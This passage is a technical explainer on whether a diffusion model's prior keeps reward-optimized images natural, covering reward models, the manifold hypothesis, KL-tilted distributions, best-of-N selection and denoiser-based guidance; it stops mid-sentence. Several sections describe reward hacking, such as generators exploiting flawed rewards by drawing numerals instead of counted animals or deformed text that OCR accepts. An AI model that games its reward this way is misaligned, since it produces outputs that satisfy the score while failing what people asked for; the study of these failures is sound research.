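# Does a Diffusion Model's Learned Prior Keep Reward-Optimized Images on the Natural-Image Manifold?

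## Diffusion models, learned rewards and the natural-image manifold

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by gradually removing noise from a random starting pattern. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image are all diffusion models. Training on very large collections of images gives such a model a prior, an implicit record of which images are likely. Developers usually also want the images to be attractive, match the prompt, or render text correctly, such as the words on a shop sign. So they score the outputs with a second program, called a reward model, and steer generation toward higher scores. They hope the prior will keep the outputs looking like natural images. Whether it does depends a good deal on which part of the system they optimize and on what "looking like natural images" means.

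### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training starts from the easy direction, which is adding noise. Take a clean image x, written as a long list of pixel values, and a list ε of the same length filled with random Gaussian numbers, and mix them. In the version that Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, use, the mixture is

z = t·x + (1 − t)·ε,

where t runs from 0 (nothing but noise) to 1 (the clean image). The network receives z and t and has to return x. Older models weight the two ingredients differently, and many networks output the noise ε instead of the image, but anyone who has z, t and one of the two can solve the equation for the other.

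The network is a denoiser that estimates the clean image x from the noisy image z. It cannot recover x exactly, because many different images could have produced the same z. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of those images, so it looks blurry when the noise is high, as *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) explains.

The denoiser also supplies a direction. Suppose the noise is simply added to the image with standard deviation σ. Then an ideal denoiser D satisfies D(z) = z + σ²·s(z), an identity on which Kharitenko, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Landing with the Score*, build a method of optimization. Here s is the score, the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images: the direction in which a small change to z makes it more probable fastest. So the arrow from a noisy picture to its denoised version is, up to scale,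 the score. (The word has nothing to do with the scores that reward models hand out.)

Generation reverses this process. The sampler starts with pure noise, uses the denoiser to estimate the clean image, moves part of the way toward that estimate, and repeats from the new position. With the mixture above and a step of length Δ, it moves a fraction Δ/(1 − t) of the way. Over 50 equal steps, the first step covers a fiftieth of the distance to the current estimate, the step that starts at the halfway point covers a twenty-fifth, and the last covers all of it. Coarse structure appears early and fine detail late. Some samplers add a little fresh noise after each step. If a sampler adds none, the starting noise alone determines the final image.

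Most current systems run this loop on a compressed latent code rather than on pixels. Li and He, who argue for going back to pixels, call latent diffusion the field's default choice. An encoder turns each training image into a code, and a decoder turns codes back into pixels, so anything an optimizer finds in the latent space must pass through the decoder to become an image. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion compresses 786,432 pixel values into 16,384 latent values, a factor of 48.

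Flow matching describes the same process from noise to image using a velocity. The network learns this velocity, which is x − ε for the mixture above, and the sampler follows it by solving the differential equation dz/dt = v(z, t). *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) treats diffusion as one way of choosing the path between noise and data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that the denoising, score and flow accounts all describe the same evolution of probability from noise to data. Results about one family therefore often apply to the other. Methods that need randomness during sampling are an exception, because a plain flow sampler has none after the first draw.

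### What reward models measure

The aesthetic score is the simplest of the common rewards. It rates how attractive an image is, using a small network on top of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It does not take the prompt as input, so an image can score well without showing what the user asked for, as *Ctrl-Z Sampling* (2025) notes.

HPS, PickScore and ImageReward take the prompt as input, along with the image. They are trained on people's judgments of generated images to predict which image people would prefer. *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025) reports that HPSv2, the second version of HPS, was trained on 798,000 choices over 433,760 image pairs. A third version, *HPSv3* (2025), has since been released. PickScore was trained on more than 500,000 preferences, according to *ReNO* (2024). HPSv2 and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, while ImageReward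 builds on BLIP, a different model of images and text.

To score text inside images, developers use optical character recognition (OCR) to transcribe it and a rule to compare the transcript with the requested text. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets the reward to max(1 − Nₑ/N, 0), where Nₑ is the number of character edits needed to turn one text into the other and N is the length of the requested text. If a sign should read OPEN and the transcript is OPFN, the reward is 0.75.

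These scores carry information about human preference. In the human evaluation in *ImageReward* (2023), a reward model picked the best of 64 samples for each prompt. On prompts from real users, people preferred the pick to Stable Diffusion's ordinary output in 67 to 73 percent of comparisons, depending on the reward model. But each score is a proxy that differs in its own way from what people want. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) points out that the original HPS was trained on images from a single generator, and that preference models combine fidelity and prompt match into one number. A high-fidelity image can therefore score well even if it matches the prompt poorly, and vice versa.

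*TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found two errors that raise the OCR reward for deformed text, even though this reward looks like the hardest to fool because it checks a fact. Text-recognition models rely on learned language patterns, so they transcribe a letter with a missing stroke as the correct letter. They also skip text that is too blurred to read.

Existing rewards often miss broken structure. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, assembled 202 same-prompt pairs of images, one clean and one with artifacts marked by human judges, and measured how often each reward scored the clean image higher, counting ties as half. HPS scored 0.53, close to chance. The eight existing rewards they tested ranged from 0.39 to 0.68, with ImageReward the highest. An optimizer using these rewards therefore loses little reward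 when it bends a tennis racket or duplicates an arm. The problem does not seem inherent in learned rewards, since a vision-language model with a prompt tuned to look for artifacts reached 0.80.

### The natural-image manifold

A 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 pixel values, and almost every way of setting them gives static. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, describe drawing random grids of pixels until a person accepts one as a natural image, which in practice would never happen. Yet a natural image always has natural neighbors, because one can deform it slightly and still have a natural image. A set that is sparse but smooth in this way is roughly what mathematicians call a low-dimensional manifold, and the manifold hypothesis holds that real images lie on or near one. The manifold's intrinsic dimension is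 the number of independent ways an image can vary while staying on it.

The best-known estimate of the dimension of natural images comes from Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They used the distances from each image to its nearest neighbors. Doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbors on a line and quadruples it on a surface, so they estimated the dimension from how quickly the number grows. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their estimates were between 26 and 43.

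The estimate of 43 for ImageNet is probably too low. Pope and colleagues had checked their method only on synthetic images with ten free inputs, where it gave about ten. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, tried it on images constructed with exactly 100 degrees of freedom, and it returned 34 to 40. The true dimension for ImageNet could therefore be 100 or more. For MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, the same method gives 13 or 14, whereas the diffusion-based estimator of Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues goes as high as 152 for the digit 9. Kamkari and colleagues got about 130 for MNIST with another diffusion-based estimator and warn that on images the answer depends strongly on the network's architecture. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) lists eight estimates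 for the digit 1 alone, which run from about 8 to 85. Nobody knows the dimension of the set of natural images, but the hypothesis only requires it to be far below the number of pixels, and for photographs even a few thousand would be low enough.

The training of diffusion models provides indirect evidence that real images have few dimensions. Li and He hid two-dimensional data in a 512-dimensional space and trained a network only 256 units wide on it. The network generated well when it had to predict clean data but failed when it had to predict noise, which fills all 512 dimensions, more than 256 units can preserve. They saw the same contrast on ImageNet with large patches of raw pixels.

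Here, "on the manifold" means on or near it. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) assumes an exact manifold for its proofs but acknowledges that real images only concentrate near one, and that the manifold's low dimension is still an empirical and conjectural premise. The set may also consist of several pieces with different dimensions.

A set of 698 pictures of one sculpted face illustrates the geometry. Each picture has 64 × 64 gray pixels, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Researchers generally believe that only three things vary across the set: two coordinates of the camera's position and the lighting. If so, the pictures lie on a three-dimensional sheet that curves through the larger space. At any one picture, three independent directions, called tangent directions, run along the sheet (camera a little to the left, camera a little higher, light a little stronger).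 The other 4,093 directions, called normal directions, are at right angles to the sheet, and a step along them gives a face with speckle or ghosting that no camera position would produce. Random static lies almost entirely in the normal directions, with an average of three parts in 4,096 of its squared length along the sheet.

The gradient of the reward, g, is the direction in which the reward rises fastest, and like any change to an image it splits into these two components. The tangent component changes the picture as moving the camera or the light would, while the normal component corrupts it. A reward network returns a number for every grid of pixels, whether or not the grid looks like a picture, and training on pictures does little to determine how that number changes in directions in which the training pictures don't vary. So there is reason to expect a large normal component. Optimization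 that stays on the manifold keeps only the tangent component, which Kharitenko and colleagues, following standard usage, call the Riemannian gradient.

### Three meanings of "on the manifold"

When people say that an image is on the manifold, they may mean that it is close to real images, that it falls within what the pretrained model produces, or that it looks plausible to a person. In practice, an image can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Zhu and colleagues report that even strong generators such as Qwen-Image deform letters, so a poster with a deformed letter can be typical of the model but unlike any real poster. No photograph is close to an image of an animal playing chess, but viewers will accept it as a cartoon. Pixel noise too faint to see moves an image away from real images, but the image still looks plausible to a person.

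Most experiments on reward optimization use the pretrained model's output as their standard, since researchers can draw unlimited samples from the original model. The manifold defined this way has no sharp edge because, as Kharitenko and colleagues observe, the noisy sampling process spreads a diffusion model's distribution over essentially the whole pixel space. The model excludes no image but makes most of them very improbable, so "within what the model produces" has to mean the region where nearly all of its samples fall.

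### Two ways to fail

Black (2023), in *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, described both of the failures that matter here, in one set of experiments. The project fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on several rewards: small JPEG files, large JPEG files, the aesthetic score, and agreement between the prompt and a description of the image written by LLaVA, a vision-language model. With enough training, every one of the tuned models destroyed all meaningful content in its images while the reward went up. That is off-manifold drift. (The aesthetic scorer turned out to have a bug, according to a footnote, so that run is weak evidence about aesthetic scores in general. The other rewards did not depend on it.)

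The other failure appeared when the prompts asked for a given number of animals. Instead of drawing the right number, the tuned model drew text that loosely resembled the number, and LLaVA rewarded these images as if the count were correct. This is on-manifold exploitation, since pictures with writing in them are ordinary pictures. A prior that pulls images back toward the pretrained manifold opposes drift by construction, but it has no particular tendency to correct a picture of an animal with a numeral beside it, because that image is already on the manifold.

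Real runs often mix the two. When Hong and colleagues trained a generator on HPS, the colors became oversaturated, which might still count as a style, but bodies also merged and extra limbs appeared, which goes beyond style. Their generator, Janus-Pro, is not a diffusion model, so the example shows that the reward permits these changes, but not whether a diffusion prior would. A loss of variety fits neither description well. Liu and colleagues found that training on PickScore without a penalty for moving away from the original model left image quality intact but collapsed the diversity of the outputs.

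### Where the optimization acts

A developer can draw many samples from an unchanged model and keep the one with the highest reward. Guidance adds a correction to each denoising step of a frozen model to steer it toward higher reward. Noise optimization, as in *ReNO*, searches for a starting noise from which the frozen model produces a high-scoring image. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which affects every image it generates afterwards.

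The choice between selecting samples and fine-tuning matters even when the reward is the same. In *ImageReward*'s evaluation on real users' prompts, people preferred the best of 64 samples, as ranked by the reward, to the baseline in 73 percent of comparisons, and preferred the output of a model fine-tuned on that reward in 58 percent.

### Measuring drift

The traditional measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares two sets of images, usually thousands in each, by passing them through Inception, an image classifier, and summarizing the classifier's internal features by their mean μ and covariance Σ. The distance is

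‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

which is zero when the two summaries agree. The choice of reference set decides which manifold FID is about: real photographs give closeness to real images, and samples from the original model give closeness to the pretrained manifold. FID passes no verdict on any single image and ignores the prompt. Two sets can share a mean and covariance and still differ. It also cannot separate damage from a change that somebody wanted, since a model tuned to paint watercolors will sit far from a reference set of photographs however good the watercolors are.

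CMMD replaces Inception with CLIP and the two summaries with the maximum mean discrepancy, which sets the average similarity of images within each set against the average similarity across sets. This drops the assumption that a mean and a covariance are enough, and it works with fewer images. It remains a comparison of whole sets, however. And because HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic score all stand on CLIP as well, a defect that leaves no trace in CLIP's features can escape the reward and the measure together. (The probability that the pretrained model itself assigns to an image is another candidate, with difficulties of its own.)

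Held-out metrics are reward models that the optimizer did not use. Liu and colleagues tracked four of them while training on other rewards: the aesthetic score, ImageReward, DeQA and UnifiedReward. If these scores fall while the trained reward climbs, something has gone wrong, but level scores are only weak evidence that nothing has. In the artifact test of Hong and colleagues, the four metrics scored 0.42, 0.68, 0.51 and 0.65. Averaging over many prompts can reveal a faint signal, but for broken structure DeQA has almost no signal, and the aesthetic score's signal has the wrong sign. Quality scores also stayed stable during the collapse in diversity. A metric that shares components with the reward is even less reliable. Liu and colleagues report that text accuracy rose from 59 to 92 percent, but they measured it with the training reward itself. If text-recognition models correct malformed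 letters, as Zhu and colleagues describe, some of that rise may come from deformed writing that the model read as correct.

Human comparison comes closest to measuring whether images look natural, but it is also the most expensive method, so studies tend to run it on few images and at the end of training. Studies usually ask raters which of two images they prefer, so a win over the baseline shows that people like the new image better, not that they find it natural. A rater who sees one pair at a time also cannot tell if the model now produces nearly the same composition for every starting noise.

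## What the pretrained model's probabilities rule out

A developer who wants high rewards and plausible images can penalize the optimizer for moving away from the pretrained model's distribution. If the penalty is the KL divergence, the optimal distribution has an exact formula. The formula shows what the prior's probabilities can prevent, and how little they prevent when the reward is weighted heavily.

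### The reward-tilted distribution

Write p(x) for the probability density of an image x under the pretrained model, with the prompt fixed, and r(x) for its reward. The developer looks for a new distribution q that maximizes

E_q[r(x)] − β·KL(q‖p).

The first term is the average reward of images drawn from q. The divergence KL(q‖p) is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over the same images, so it grows as q gives more probability to images that are rare under p. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a probability ratio of e, about 2.7. The objective subtracts β points of reward for each nat of divergence.

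The solution is the reward-tilted distribution,

p*(x) = p(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the total probability one. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, give the standard proof, which is short. Putting the formula for p* into the definition of the divergence gives

KL(q‖p*) = KL(q‖p) − E_q[r(x)]/β + log Z,

and multiplying by β and rearranging gives

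E_q[r(x)] − β·KL(q‖p) = β·log Z − β·KL(q‖p*).

The left side is what the developer wants to maximize. On the right, β·log Z does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best q is p*.

The tilted distribution p*(x) is zero wherever p(x) is zero, however high the reward, so it cannot leave the support of p, the set of images to which the model gives any density. This would rule out unnatural images if the model gave them a density of exactly zero, but it gives every image some density, whether or not its sampler adds noise. *D-Flow* (Ben-Hamu, Puny et al., 2024) points out that, under mild assumptions, a flow sampler, which adds no noise, maps starting noises to images one to one and leaves no image out. Every grid of static therefore has its own starting noise, and because Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere,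 the static has positive density too.

What remains is a matter of degree. Take a natural image and a version of it with an artifact. Suppose the artifact version is 200 nats less likely under p, a factor of about 10⁸⁷, and scores 2 points more. Under p*, the log of its density relative to the natural image is

−200 + 2/β.

Under p*, the artifact's log-density is 198 nats below the other image's at β = 1 and 100 nats below it at β = 0.02. The two images are equally likely at β = 0.01, and at β = 0.005 the artifact's log-density is 200 nats higher. A small enough β reverses any finite gap in log-density. As β approaches zero, p* concentrates on the highest-scoring images anywhere in pixel space.

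For an image, 200 nats is also a small gap. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) measured the densities of 192 samples from a diffusion model of 256 × 256 face photographs. The standard deviation across samples was 0.41 bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-density divided by the number of pixel values. Over an image's 196,608 pixel values, that is about 56,000 nats, so the log-densities of two ordinary faces from the same model typically differ by hundreds of times more than those of the artifact and the natural image in the example. Comparing the densities of two single images is evidently a poor way to predict which kind of image a model will produce.

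### Density at a point and the probability of a region

A density is probability per unit of volume, so how often a kind of image appears depends on its density multiplied by the volume it occupies. In a space with 196,608 dimensions, these volumes differ enormously.

The image with the highest probability density may almost never be sampled. If every pixel value is drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, with zero displayed as middle gray, the image with the highest density is uniformly gray. Its log density exceeds that of a typical sample by about 98,000 nats, yet a random draw will almost never land near it. As Ben-Hamu and colleagues note, nearly all the probability of such noise lies at a distance of about √d from zero, where d is the number of values. Here that distance is about 443. Each image at that distance has a lower density than the gray one, but there are so many of them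 that together they hold nearly all the probability.

The same reasoning raises the threshold in the worked example. Suppose images with this kind of artifact make up one in a million of the model's ordinary samples, and all score 2 points more than everything else. Each may be 200 nats less likely than a clean image, but an artifact can vary in many more ways, which offsets most of that difference. The log-odds of getting an artifact under p* are then about −13.8 + 2/β, since the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. Artifacts become the majority once β falls below 0.145, which is more than fourteen times the earlier threshold of 0.01, because that threshold compared only one image with one other image.

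When the reward is bounded, the pretrained model's probability for a set of images limits how probable that set can become after tilting. If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by R, tilting can multiply the probability by at most exp(R/β). The text-accuracy reward described earlier runs from 0 to 1, so at β = 0.1 the factor is at most about 22,000, and a defect that appears in one in a million samples from the pretrained model can appear in at most 2.2 percent of tilted samples. At β = 0.07 the bound for the same defect exceeds 100 percent, so it rules out nothing. The guarantee is strong when β is large compared with R, and it weakens exponentially fast as β shrinks.

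### Images with the highest density

A developer could use p(x) to check single images if high density meant a natural appearance. Karczewski and colleagues tested this by looking for the images with the highest density. They run an ordinary sampler to a chosen noise level, then finish without the fresh noise it would normally add. For Gaussian data, this procedure ends at the most likely clean image given the noisy one. For real images it is only an approximation, but it works well enough that on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, none of 512 ordinary samples had a higher density than the image it found.

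The high-density images do not look like photographs. Stopping at a high noise level gives blank images, stopping at a moderate one gives cartoon-like drawings, and stopping at a low one gives blurry pictures. The training data contained no cartoons. On the face model, ordinary samples averaged 1.01 bits per dimension and the high-density images averaged −4.01, where lower means higher density (a density can exceed one, so the figure can be negative). Over a whole image, the model's log-density is on average about 680,000 nats higher for the unnatural pictures than for ordinary samples. Stable Diffusion 2.1 behaved the same way in its latent space, although the evidence there is a visual comparison.

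Blurring a real photograph has a similar effect. When Karczewski and colleagues blurred 192 test photographs of faces, the likelihood always rose, and it rose more with stronger blur. Across these images, the likelihood had a 97 percent correlation with the size of the compressed PNG file, with smaller files being likelier. That figure probably overstates the relationship among sharp photographs, because the set consisted of each photograph at seven levels of blur, and blur affects both likelihood and file size.

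Ben-Hamu and colleagues give a simpler demonstration with a flow model trained on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels. A test image had 2.02 bits per dimension, which fell to 1.84 after they set a square in the middle to zero (Karczewski and colleagues describe this as inserting a gray patch). An image of this size has 49,152 pixel values, so the drop of 0.18 bits per dimension makes the damaged image about 6,100 nats more likely than the intact one. This is a single pair of images, but it shows that the check can fail badly.

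The problem was known before these experiments. In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) first considered using the diffusion model's own likelihoods to find unusual images. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, these likelihoods correlated poorly with two standard measures of how crowded an image's neighborhood is in a classifier's feature space. The diffusion model's likelihoods are only approximate, but that was not the cause. The researchers also tried DenseFlow, a different type of generator that computes likelihoods exactly, and it gave sketches a higher likelihood than real photographs (average negative log-likelihood of 1.2 versus 3.4), although sketches are rare in the training data.

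*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues that a model can give a region very high density and still never produce a sample from it, because the region has so little volume that its total probability is negligible. Blurry pictures and flat drawings occupy such regions because they have few independent ways to vary while remaining the same sort of picture. The paradox therefore arises only with images simpler than the training data.

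Low density is also an unreliable sign of damage, because unusual and broken images can both be improbable. When Sehwag and colleagues steered a diffusion model toward sparse neighborhoods in feature space, the images were realistic but unusual under moderate steering and broken under strong steering.

This affects any optimizer that searches for a single best image. Maximizing r(x)/β + log p(x) looks like the KL-regularized objective, but it leaves out the log q(x) term, which penalizes q for concentrating on a few images. With the reward set to zero, the full objective returns p itself and therefore ordinary samples, whereas the shortened one looks for the most likely image, which may well be a cartoon or a gray card. Ben-Hamu and colleagues considered adding the image's log-likelihood to their own objective and doubted for this reason that it would be a good prior. (Their method optimizes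 the starting noise instead.)

### Choosing the best of N samples

The cleanest way to use the prior is best-of-N selection, which draws N samples from the unmodified model and keeps the one with the highest reward. No reward gradient changes the pixels, the sampler or the weights, so every output is an image the model generated in the ordinary way.

The distribution of the selected image has a simple form. For an image x, let F(x) be the probability that a fresh sample scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that selection returns x with probability

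F(x)ᴺ − F⁻(x)ᴺ,

assuming finitely many possible outputs and no ties. This is at most N times the original probability of x, since selection can return an image only if one of the N draws produced it. An artifact that appears in one sample per million can therefore appear in at most 16 per million after best-of-16 selection, even if the reward model gives it an enormous score. The tilted distribution has no such ceiling that holds regardless of the reward.

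The KL divergence from the original model is also small. It is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N,

which for N = 16 is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. Many papers had used this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound, with a model that has two equally likely outputs: the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N becomes. For images, the bound should be close to exact as long as the reward rarely ties, because two independent samples are practically never the same. Their proof covers models with finitely many outputs, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to continuous ones such as diffusion models.

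The divergence grows so slowly with N that best-of-N cannot move far from the prior. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples per image. This protects the method from drift but also limits the rewards it can reach, so developers who want higher rewards use gradients or fine-tuning.

A limit of a factor of N does not help against flaws that are already common. Suppose 5 percent of ordinary samples ignore part of the prompt in a way that makes the picture prettier, and the reward model scores all of these above the rest. Selecting the best of 16 samples then produces a flawed image whenever at least one sample has the flaw, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 percent. The divergence is still below 1.84 nats, and each selected picture looks natural. This is on-manifold exploitation, since selection does not alter the images.

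Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, measured the effect on FLUX.1-dev. They searched with enough compute to generate 96 images per prompt at 30 steps each. They then scored the selected images on rewards not used to select them, and had a vision-language model grade several aspects of quality out of 100.

| Reward used for selection | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Model grader |
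|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting images by aesthetic score slightly lowered their CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, and selecting by CLIPScore slightly lowered their aesthetic score. The grader's marks still rose in every case, so selection improved the images overall even with a narrow reward. The harm was clearer on T2I-CompBench, whose prompts specify colors, shapes, textures and relations between objects. Selecting by aesthetic score there lowered texture accuracy from 0.629 to 0.583, while selecting by ImageReward raised it to 0.736. Both searches used the same model and budget, so the difference comes from the reward.

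Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking. They argue that the selected images stay within the learned distribution, which is true by construction of each image alone but less true of the set. In their ImageNet experiments, selecting with a classifier made each image easier to recognize as its class, but variety within the class shrank as the search grew. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) describes the same trade-off between prettiness and prompt match when selecting from up to 195 candidates made by a generator that is not a diffusion model. Exploitation by selection therefore needs only a biased reward and a generator, diffusion or not, whose ordinary samples vary in the direction of that bias.

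### How hard the tilted distribution is to sample

Best-of-N only approximates p*. Rejection sampling gives exact samples when the maximum reward is known. It draws an image from p, keeps it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), and otherwise draws again. But it can be slow. With a reward between 0 and 1 and β = 0.04, an image that scores 0.5 is kept about once in 270,000 attempts. A faster method would have to use the denoiser.

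Whether a fast method exists depends on the reward. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) answers this question for some of the simplest rewards. It assumes access to the exact score of p at every noise level, which an ideal diffusion model supplies.

Linear rewards are easy. Such a reward is a weighted sum of the pixel values, v·x, and overall brightness is an example. If noising turns an image x into √(1 − σ²)·x plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the score of the tilted distribution at a noisy image z is

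v/√(1 − σ²) + s_σ(z + σ²v/√(1 − σ²)),

where s_σ is the score of the original model. The sampler shifts the noisy image along v, queries the original score there, and adds a constant multiple of v. No retraining is necessary, and the result follows the tilted distribution as closely as one likes.

Rewards that grow with the square of a few weighted sums are also tractable. The exponential of a square can be written as an average of exponentials of linear functions, using an identity from physics. The sampler can therefore draw a suitable linear reward at random and use the linear method. The number of weighted sums must be small because the running time grows exponentially with it.

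Reversing the sign makes the problem intractable in the worst case. A reward of −c(w·x)² penalizes an image whenever a single weighted sum of its values differs from zero. Moitra and colleagues show that a fast sampler for every such reward and every p would solve the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. They let p be uniform over all lists of +1s and −1s, and let w be the numbers to split. For example, the signs +, −, −, +, −, − give a valid split of 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 because the signed numbers sum to zero. If a valid split exists and c = d + 5, where d is the length of the list, p* puts at least 200/201 of its probability on valid splits, so one sample would almost always reveal a solution. The partition problem is NP-hard, so such a sampler would let randomized algorithms quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick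 to check. Few computer scientists believe this is possible.

The theorem rules out a general method that samples p* efficiently for every model and every reward, even when the scores are exact. It does not show that tilting Stable Diffusion by an aesthetic score is hard. The theorem's base distribution is nothing like a collection of images, and its proof relies on rewards with exponentially large coefficients, so a method whose running time grows with the strength of the reward could still exist, though the three researchers think this unlikely. A neural reward model is neither linear nor quadratic, and tilting by one might be easier or harder than in those cases. How errors in a trained network's scores affect tilting is largely an open question.

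Changing the penalty can remove the difficulty, but it can also move samples to where the pretrained model's density is low. In *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, Moitra and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a penalty on the squared distance that each sample moves. The optimal procedure then takes an ordinary sample x and moves it to the point y that maximizes r(y) − λ‖y − x‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is easy to compute for negative quadratic rewards, which are hard under KL. But once x has been drawn, the distance penalty does not depend on the pretrained density p. In their one-dimensional example, the base distribution has two equal humps, at −2 and 2, and the reward peaks at 2. The KL version leaves the humps roughly in place and reduces the left one's share from 50 to about 11 percent. The distance version moves the left hump to 0, where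 the original density is about 3 percent of its peak.

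## How the denoiser pulls an image back toward the data

The sampler might limit where an optimizer can go, even though the model's probabilities set no hard limit. At every step, the sampler applies the denoiser, which moves the picture toward images like those in the training set. If an optimizer adds something unnatural, later steps may remove it. This is the best argument that the prior keeps optimized images natural, and it can be proved under idealized conditions.

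### Tweedie's formula and projection

The identity D(z) = z + σ²·s(z), which links the denoiser to the score, is Tweedie's formula. Its derivation is short. Noisy images z = x + σ·ε have the density

p_σ(z) = ∫ p(x)·N(z; x, σ²I) dx,

where N(z; x, σ²I) is the Gaussian density centered on the clean image x. Differentiating with respect to z multiplies the integrand by (x − z)/σ². Dividing by p_σ(z) then gives an average over the clean images that could have produced z:

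s(z) = (E[x | z] − z)/σ².

An ideal denoiser returns E[x | z], so rearranging gives the formula. Differentiating D once more gives its Jacobian,

J(z) = I + σ²·∇s(z) = Cov(x | z)/σ²,

where Cov(x | z) describes how the clean images that could have produced z differ from one another. *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics with Respect to Data Geometries and Denoisers* (2024) derives the same kind of relation for flow matching. For the mixture t·x + (1 − t)·ε, the factor 1/σ² becomes t/(1 − t)².

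Suppose that clean images lie exactly on a smooth manifold and that σ is small. The images that could plausibly have produced z then all lie in a small, nearly flat patch of the manifold around the point nearest to z. Their average is close to that point, so the denoiser approximately projects z onto the manifold. These images vary by about σ in each tangent direction and hardly at all in the normal directions, so the eigenvalues of J are close to 1 in the tangent directions and close to 0 in the normal directions. Multiplying a reward gradient by J therefore keeps the tangent component and removes the normal one.

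Kharitenko and colleagues prove bounds for both approximations. The denoiser differs from the projection by at most K·σ·|log σ|³, and the same bound applies to the difference between their Jacobians. On the manifold itself, the projection's Jacobian is exactly the tangent projection. The bounds hold at points close enough to the manifold to have a single nearest point on it, and they assume a smooth manifold of finite extent with a smooth density. The constant K depends on the manifold and the density, and nobody knows its value for photographs.

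### A worked example in the plane

Suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane and follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the added noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5. Noisy points then have variance 1.25 horizontally and 0.25 vertically. The score at the point (2, 3) is (−2/1.25, −3/0.25), or (−1.6, −12). Multiplying the score by σ² = 0.25 and adding the point gives the denoised estimate, (1.6, 0).

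An exact projection would give (2, 0). The denoiser removes the vertical offset but also shrinks the horizontal coordinate by a fifth, because points near the mean are more likely. Its Jacobian multiplies horizontal changes by 0.8 and vertical changes by 0. At σ = 0.1 the horizontal factor is 0.99, so the denoiser is very nearly a projection.

DDIM is a common sampler that adds no fresh noise. When it lowers the noise level from σ to σ′, it moves the image a fraction a = 1 − σ′/σ of the way to the denoiser's estimate. *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (Permenter and Yuan, 2023) shows that if the denoiser were an exact projection, each step would be gradient descent on half the squared distance to the data, with step size a. With a = 0.1, each step multiplies the vertical offset by 0.9, and 50 steps reduce an offset of 3 to about 0.015.

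If a reward pushes the point upward by 0.05 after every denoising step, the offset n becomes 0.9·n + 0.05 at each step and settles at 0.5, ten times the size of the push. If the sampler instead applies the push first and denoises the result, the denoiser returns a point on the axis whether the push is 0.05 or 5. The offset then becomes 0.9·n + 0.1·0 at each step and shrinks to zero.

The second order also weakens useful pushes. A horizontal push of 0.05 applied before denoising moves the point by only 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.004, so the developer needs pushes 12.5 times as large to make the same progress along the axis. The second order keeps its advantage even with these larger pushes, because the vertical part vanishes whatever its size.

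Many samplers finish by moving all the way to the denoiser's estimate. In this example, that step would remove the accumulated offset of 0.5 and leave at most the final push of 0.05, even if the gradient is added after denoising. Crude guidance would do little lasting harm if denoisers were exact all the way down to zero noise, so the harm depends largely on how trained denoisers behave at low noise.

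### Applying the gradient before the denoiser

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising as Projection*, turn the better order into an algorithm. Written for a reward with gradient g, their update is

x′ = (1 − a)·x + a·D(x + η·g(x)),

where η sets the strength of the push. Each step needs one reward gradient and one call to the denoiser. The usual form of gradient guidance adds η·g(x) outside the denoiser instead.

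Kharitenko and colleagues had used the Jacobian as well. Their method repeats

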